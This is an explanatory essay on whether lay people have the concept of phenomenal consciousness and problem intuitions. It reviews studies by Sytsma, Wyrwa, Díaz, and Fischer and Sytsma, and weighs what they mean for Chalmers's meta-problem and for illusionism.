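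The study of everyday English therefore makes it less likely that "experience" is the ordinary word for phenomenal consciousness, but it also makes "experiencing red" a poorer test of whether people have the concept. Sytsma can still use both findings against a realist who insists that the word expresses the concept. If it did, lay people should have denied that Jimmy experienced red. But if the word seldom expresses the concept, the 2019 experiment does little to answer the ambiguity objection, because lay people may have misunderstood "experience" just as critics think they misunderstood "see".

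Sytsma and Fischer also looked for a better word, using a computer model of two online philosophy encyclopedias to find words that philosophers use in similar ways to "experience". The familiar nouns they found were "perception", "awareness" and "sensation". Outside philosophy, people mostly use "perception" and "awareness" for noticing or understanding things. "Sensation" is closer, but it usually means a physical feeling, and lay people do not group sights with physical feelings. Other languages may have a suitable word, though the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that no known language has one that covers both what we see and what we feel.

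### Has anyone measured the concept?

If no everyday word reliably picks out phenomenal consciousness, researchers need another way to find out whether lay people have the concept, and Wyrwa argues that nobody has found one yet. Researchers assumed that "seeing red" and "feeling pain" would make lay people think of phenomenal consciousness, because philosophers use these phrases as examples of it. But the experiments were meant partly to discover how lay people understand such phrases. Wyrwa concludes that we do not know whether lay people have the concept.

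He describes two ways to measure it. One is to describe a mental state so that participants notice what it feels like, without using jargon or teaching them anything new. This is difficult. Someone who reads Wyrwa's example, "when you hear your favorite music, its melody makes you feel joy", may think about what the joy is like, or only about the tune, a faster heartbeat and a tapping foot. Researchers would first have to establish which descriptions work, and Wyrwa found no study that had tried.

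Experimenters could instead ask about the full range of mental states, both those that philosophers count as phenomenally conscious and those that they do not, and see whether lay people sort them the same way. Participants would read about some agents that consciousness researchers think have phenomenally conscious states and others that they think have only non-phenomenal states. Wyrwa would credit lay people with the concept only if they ascribed both kinds of state to the first group of agents and only non-phenomenal states to the second. He checked 16 papers published between 2008 and 2021 and found that none covered the full range of phenomenally conscious states.

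This second method would be better at finding the concept than at showing that people lack it. If lay people sorted a long and varied list as philosophers do, the concept would explain this well, because few other features are shared by all the states on one side and absent from those on the other. But if they said that a robot sees, hears and smells but does not feel pain, joy or anger, critics could again say that people took the perception words functionally and the others phenomenally. A longer list would not settle the matter, because researchers would still need to know what participants meant by each word.

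Sytsma and Fischer think we should doubt that the concept is widespread until realists produce evidence that it is. Wyrwa agrees that realists should give reasons for the obviousness claim, but he does not think the experiments so far count against it. He seems too strict here. If phenomenal consciousness were as obvious as realists have said, at least one of the everyday phrases they use to introduce it should have brought it to mind. "See red" and "experience red" did not, and this is some evidence against the obviousness claim, even if lay people could have the concept and express it in other ways.

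## Direct tests of the hard-problem intuition, and what follows for Chalmers and for illusionism

To explain why people think consciousness poses a hard problem, we first need to know who thinks so. Chalmers uses the term "problem intuitions" for dispositions to judge that consciousness poses a special problem. The central ones are that physical processes cannot explain consciousness and that it is not a physical process. Others concern knowledge, such as whether we can know what it is like to be a bat, and possibility, such as whether your green could be my red.

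In 2018, Chalmers's working assumption was that problem intuitions are widespread, or at least have a widely shared basis in how human minds work. He said that evidence could overturn this assumption and that hardly anyone had looked for such evidence. But he seemed fairly confident, since he also wrote that it is easy to get ordinary people to express puzzlement about how brain processes could explain consciousness.

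Chalmers asks why "we" think there is a problem, but Sytsma and Ozdemir doubt that "we" includes many people outside philosophy. Someone who lacks the concept of phenomenal consciousness cannot wonder how the brain produces it. If that is right, the robot experiments are evidence against Chalmers's assumption that many people see a problem, even though the researchers did not ask participants what science can explain.

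An early version of their paper had the subtitle *Evidence that Problem Intuitions Are Not Widespread*, while the later subtitle refers to the concept of phenomenal consciousness instead. The later subtitle fits the experiment better, because people who lack the concept may still have the intuitions. A person with no concept of inflation cannot wonder what causes inflation, but she can still wonder why bread costs more than it did last year. In the same way, someone with no general concept covering colours, pains and emotions could wonder how brain tissue makes a stubbed toe hurt. Chalmers thinks that most people do have narrower concepts, such as that of feeling pain, and the robot experiments give little reason to doubt it. Researchers therefore have to ask people whether they find it puzzling that the brain produces such feelings.

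### Can science explain it?

In 2018, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people whether science will someday be able to fully explain a range of phenomena. As Díaz reports in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, the more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less people thought science could explain it. However, Sytsma and Ozdemir pointed out that for the vast majority of items, the average answer was on the side of the midpoint toward science being able to explain the phenomenon.

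People think that experience is harder for science to explain than other things, but most expect science to succeed. This is much weaker than the hard-problem intuition that even a complete scientific account would leave experience out. Still, something about subjective experience makes people less confident that science can explain it, and this could be the "widely shared basis" that Chalmers has in mind.

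### Pain and water

Philosophers who think that consciousness resists explanation have often contrasted pain with water. They say that once we know water is H2O, nothing about water is left to explain, but that knowing which brain activity goes with pain does not explain the feeling in the same way. Rodrigo Díaz, a philosopher then at the University of Bern, tested whether lay people see this contrast.

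In the first study, 58 people read two short stories. In one, neuroscientists have found that every pain involves activity in a particular brain region, and that where the activity occurs in that region determines whether the pain feels throbbing or stabbing. In the other, chemists have found that every sample of water is H2O, and that the type of oxygen in it affects its freezing point. Participants rated, from 1 to 6, whether the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and whether the feeling of pain is "just" that activity, and they answered matching questions about water. The average rating for full explanation was 4.38 for both pain and water. The average rating for "just" was 4.33 for pain and 4.59 for water, and the difference was not significant.

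Participants in the story about pain read that brain activity determines how pain feels, which comes close to giving them the answer. Díaz therefore ran a second study in which some people read only that pain and brain activity are correlated and others read no story. This made no significant difference, and large majorities again agreed with both statements about pain. In a third study, Díaz tried to bring out the intuition by telling participants that pain is subjective and brain activity objective, that people have debated the relationship between them for centuries, and that it remains controversial whether they are the same thing.

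| Díaz's study | Participants | Brain activity fully explains pain | Pain is just brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about pain and water | 58 | 81% | 79% |
| Varying amounts of information | 64 | 81% | 77% |
| Told that the question is controversial | 60 | 47% | 57% |

The first two studies are good evidence that most people do not spontaneously object to reducing pain to brain activity. They are weaker evidence that people see no difference between pain and water. In the second study, participants were significantly more willing to reduce water than pain. The difference looked larger among those who had read less, but with only about 20 people in each group, this could be chance. The ratings for water are also surprisingly low for a textbook fact. Some participants may have objected to the words "fully" or "just" regardless of the topic, which would make water a poor benchmark.

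In the third study, agreement fell to about half. The new story may have helped people to see the problem, but people who hear that experts disagree may also just move towards the middle of the scale. Díaz looked at the reasons given by the 26 participants who denied that pain is just brain activity. Fifteen expressed something like a problem intuition, for example that pain is "more than just neural activity". Fifteen complained that the science is poor or incomplete, and four did both. On this count, a quarter of all participants had a problem intuition, close to the share who had rejected the reduction in the earlier studies. But the people who classified the answers often disagreed, and Díaz warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

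### Who has the intuition, and why

Díaz's fourth study, with 119 people, also included statements in favour of a gap, such as that the feeling of pain is a different thing from the brain activity and that the brain activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain. When Díaz combined the answers into a single score, 41% of participants leaned towards seeing a problem, 48% leaned against and 11% were exactly in the middle.

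Díaz concludes from the four studies that problem intuitions are not widespread. That is right if "widespread" means that most people have them without prompting, but 41% is a lot of people. Oddly, participants on average leaned slightly towards agreeing both that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain (4.24 on a scale from 1 to 7) and that it cannot explain what it is like to feel pain (4.33). Some people may agree with whatever a survey puts to them, or the phrase "what it is like" may bring out a puzzle that "the properties of pain" does not. These results seem to support Chalmers's prediction that much would depend on how researchers word the claims.

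The fourth study also examined why some people have problem intuitions. Participants who thought the science in the story was good or nearly complete tended to have fewer. Neither scores on a test of reflective thinking nor scores on a questionnaire about "inward thinking" significantly predicted these intuitions. Díaz infers that problem intuitions arise from doubts about the science, which are unrelated to the nature of consciousness, and takes this to suggest that there is no hard problem.

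But people's intuitions could influence their ratings of the science, rather than the reverse. Someone who is sure that pain is more than brain activity will probably think poorly of a text that says brain activity determines how pain feels. Díaz replied that inward thinking did not account for the link between the ratings and the intuitions. However, the questionnaire on inward thinking asked about things such as whether examining one's feelings helps to solve personal problems. A person can be very bad at that and still know exactly what a toothache feels like. Díaz's evidence about how many people have problem intuitions is therefore much better than the evidence about where those intuitions come from.

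None of this shows that lay people lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Díaz assumes they can grasp it, and chose pain as the state most likely to bring it to mind. People can have the concept and see no gap, as many philosophers do. Chalmers cites a survey of professional philosophers in which 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind (the view that it is wholly physical) and 27% rejected it.

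Díaz's results raise a difficulty for Sytsma's naive account. If people think a pain is in the foot, they should not think it is just brain activity, yet almost four in five agreed that the feeling of pain is just brain activity. Sytsma could reply that people distinguish the pain from the feeling of it. But then they have some concept of the feeling, and that concept is close to the one Chalmers says they have.

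Díaz tested only problem intuitions about pain, and expects those about colour to be even rarer. Chalmers, however, expects the thought that your green could be my red to be among the most robust problem intuitions. These predictions conflict, or nearly do, and we can't tell which is right by studying only pain.

### Zombies and duplicates

A well-known argument against physicalism relies on the intuition that philosophical zombies are possible. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious human but has no felt experience. According to the argument, if we can clearly conceive of such a being, then phenomenal consciousness is not physical.

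Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, suspected that the word "zombie" makes it easier to accept that a philosophical zombie lacks conscious experience, since in ordinary English the word suggests a film monster that feels nothing. They asked lay people to imagine the same being, called either a "zombie" or a "duplicate", and people were more likely to accept that it was dark inside when it was called a "zombie". According to the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma’s “Zombie Intuitions”*, only a small minority found philosophical zombies conceivable under the neutral wording. The researchers inferred this from what people said about the imagined being because, in an earlier test, lay people could not competently answer direct questions about conceivability.

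Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, replied that Fischer and Sytsma had asked the wrong question. If someone asked him whether a physical duplicate of him would be conscious, he would say "Yes, of course!", because he thinks physical duplicates are conscious in any world much like ours. The zombie argument requires only that one can conceive of a duplicate that is not conscious.

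Keith Frankish, a leading illusionist, rejects the zombie argument and would be glad to see the word "zombie" disappear from the debate. But in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness* (2022), he doubts that the study shows that people lack the intuition behind the argument. Participants needed to imagine a being with all our physical properties and nothing else, but they may have imagined one that also has whatever normally comes with those properties, much as anyone asked to imagine a duplicate fire would assume that it burns.

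This objection seems right. The study is a good reason not to trust intuitions about beings called "zombies", but people who expect a duplicate to be conscious may still be able to conceive of one that is not. The study therefore adds little to Díaz's evidence that problem intuitions are uncommon.

### How many people does Chalmers need?

By 2020, Chalmers was more specific about who has problem intuitions. In a passage Díaz quotes from *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, Chalmers says that "a good majority of people" tend to report them, or at least that most reflective people in today's Western societies do. The weaker claim could be true even if many unreflective people, and many people in other societies, do not report them.

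Díaz's fourth study found no evidence that more reflective people have more problem intuitions. If anything, the more reflective participants had slightly fewer. But Díaz measured reflection with a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tests whether people check their first answers and reveals little about whether they have ever thought about their own experience.

Chalmers can also reply that people have the problem intuition but judge against it. He points out that someone may be inclined to think that consciousness is non-physical and still judge that it is physical, because she has other reasons to believe so. Similarly, the ground seems still to us, though we agree that the Earth moves. Díaz's participants might have had a problem intuition but deferred to the neuroscientists in the story. However, most people who read no story also accepted the reduction, and Chalmers grants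 that it is not obvious that there is always an underlying intuition. He would need independent evidence of it in people who deny that there is a problem.

Chalmers's project does not require most people to have these intuitions, though. He says that even if his assumption is false, it would be worth explaining the intuitions of those who have them. The hard problem does not require a majority either, since a minority could be right about it. But if few people have the intuitions, that would change the kind of explanation to look for.

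Irvine (2019) sets out why in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*. Most proposed solutions to the meta-problem appeal to basic features of the mind. One proposal, for example, is that we can tell by introspection that we are in pain but learn nothing about the brain mechanisms involved, so pain seems simple and non-physical. Chalmers often criticises such proposals for not showing that problem intuitions are bound to arise. But everyone presumably has the same basic features, so the better a proposal explains why some people have the intuitions, the harder it is to see how others could lack them.

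Irvine thinks the difference is more plausibly explained by what she calls shallow factors, which vary across a population, such as styles of thinking, academic commitments and biases in how people select and weigh information. The philosopher François Kammerer objected that some people keep their problem intuitions however many illusionist arguments they hear, which suggests a deeper cause. Irvine replied that a factor can vary between people and still be very hard to change in any one of them, as political convictions can.

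If shallow factors explain why only some people have problem intuitions, realists are in some difficulty. Chalmers thinks realists should expect consciousness, or its basis, to explain our judgments about consciousness. But if everyone is phenomenally conscious and only some people have problem intuitions, consciousness cannot explain the difference between them. Irvine notes that it could still be one cause of the intuitions, though not a sufficient one. Oxygen, for example, helps cause every house fire but does not explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not. Irvine therefore thinks the variation favours illusionism, but says the argument is far from decisive.

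### The reverse meta-problem

Ozdemir draws a more radical conclusion in the 2022 thesis. Philosophers who argue that consciousness is not physical generally claim that phenomenal consciousness exists and that there is a gap between it and anything physical science can explain. Ozdemir argues that they defend both claims by appealing to intuitions, that these intuitions could support the claims only if they were natural and therefore widespread, and that the evidence suggests they are not. On this view, the meta-problem becomes less interesting, and realists face a "reverse meta-problem" of explaining why we should believe in phenomenal consciousness at all if so few people find it intuitive.

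Díaz's findings about the explanatory gap do not show that belief in phenomenal consciousness is rare. Like most people, physicalist realists think pain is just brain activity, yet they still believe that it feels like something. To show that the belief is rare, Ozdemir has to rely on studies of the concept, such as those with the robot, and critics dispute what those studies show.

Even if the belief is rare, a realist can answer that people need not notice everything about their own experience. Most people never notice the blind spot in each eye until someone shows them how to find it. But almost anyone can find it in a minute with a cross and a dot on a piece of paper, and realists have no demonstration that works as well.

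Owesen (2021), in *Language on Holiday and the Philosophy of Mind*, is more cautious than Ozdemir, finding no compelling evidence that lay people believe in phenomenal consciousness and concluding that we cannot yet say whether common sense favours realism or its denial. That would remove a common argument for realism but, unlike the reverse meta-problem, would not put the burden of proof on realists.

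### An illusion or a mistake?

Illusionists, like Sytsma, deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, but they also have to say that it seems to exist, so his findings don't clearly support them. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, prefers the name "illusionism" to "eliminativism" partly because "eliminativism" suggests that belief in phenomenal consciousness is "simply a theoretical error". He thinks that introspection gives us a partial and distorted view of our mental states, making complex physical states seem like simple feels. As with a visual illusion, the appearance remains after we learn the truth. Frankish suggests that evolution may even have built it into us.

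An illusion of that kind should affect nearly everyone. If only people with philosophical training report it, the simpler explanation is that they have made a theoretical mistake and passed it on to their students. This explanation would still deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, but it would rely more on the history of philosophy than on the psychology of introspection. Irvine's argument supports a similar conclusion. If the illusion comes from mechanisms that everyone shares, illusionists have as much trouble as realists explaining why some people are not puzzled.

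The mistake view has some support among illusionists. SelfAwarePatterns' *Regular people* (2020), a blog post about Díaz's research, says that Frankish and the philosopher Peter Carruthers often have to work to convince students that there is a hard problem. Frankish also writes that zombie thought experiments probably encourage us to adopt a theory of consciousness. That sounds more like being persuaded of something than like experiencing a perceptual illusion, such as a stick looking bent in water.

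Illusionists can reply that everyone has the illusion but most people do not report it. Whether this reply works depends on what they take the illusion to be. Frankish allows that introspection may directly produce dispositions to judge that experiences have felt qualities. On that version, people without such dispositions do not have the illusion. He also allows that introspection may first produce something more like a perception, on which people may or may not base a judgment. Lay people could then have the illusion without ever thinking about it, just as a straight stick in water can look bent to someone who pays no attention to it.

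Another version of illusionism, the "outward-looking" one that Frankish describes, fits Sytsma's naive account closely. On this version, experience makes things outside the mind seem to have qualities that they do not have. For example, a tomato seems to have a simple redness on its skin, and a foot seems to have a pain in it. Sytsma says that lay people locate colours and pains in roughly these places. If he is right, they do report the illusion, but they describe it as a fact about objects and body parts.

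However, the outward-looking version does not explain problem intuitions by itself. Someone who takes the redness to be on the tomato has no reason yet to wonder how the brain produces it. She would first have to learn that, according to physics, the tomato has no such quality, and then conclude that the quality must be in her mind. That conclusion is theoretical, and illusionists think it is mistaken. So this version would combine an illusion that everyone has with a mistake that mostly philosophers make. It seems to fit Sytsma's evidence better than other illusionist views do, though it depends on the naive account being right about both colours and pains.

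Realists can make the same kind of reply. A dog can be in pain without having the concept of pain, and people could all be phenomenally conscious without having the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers would then have learned to describe something that was already there. A belief isn't false just because people learn it from books, as most of chemistry shows. But this reply weakens the realists' case more than the illusionists', because realists have mostly relied on the claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious, whereas chemists have evidence for atoms that doesn't depend on anyone finding them obvious.
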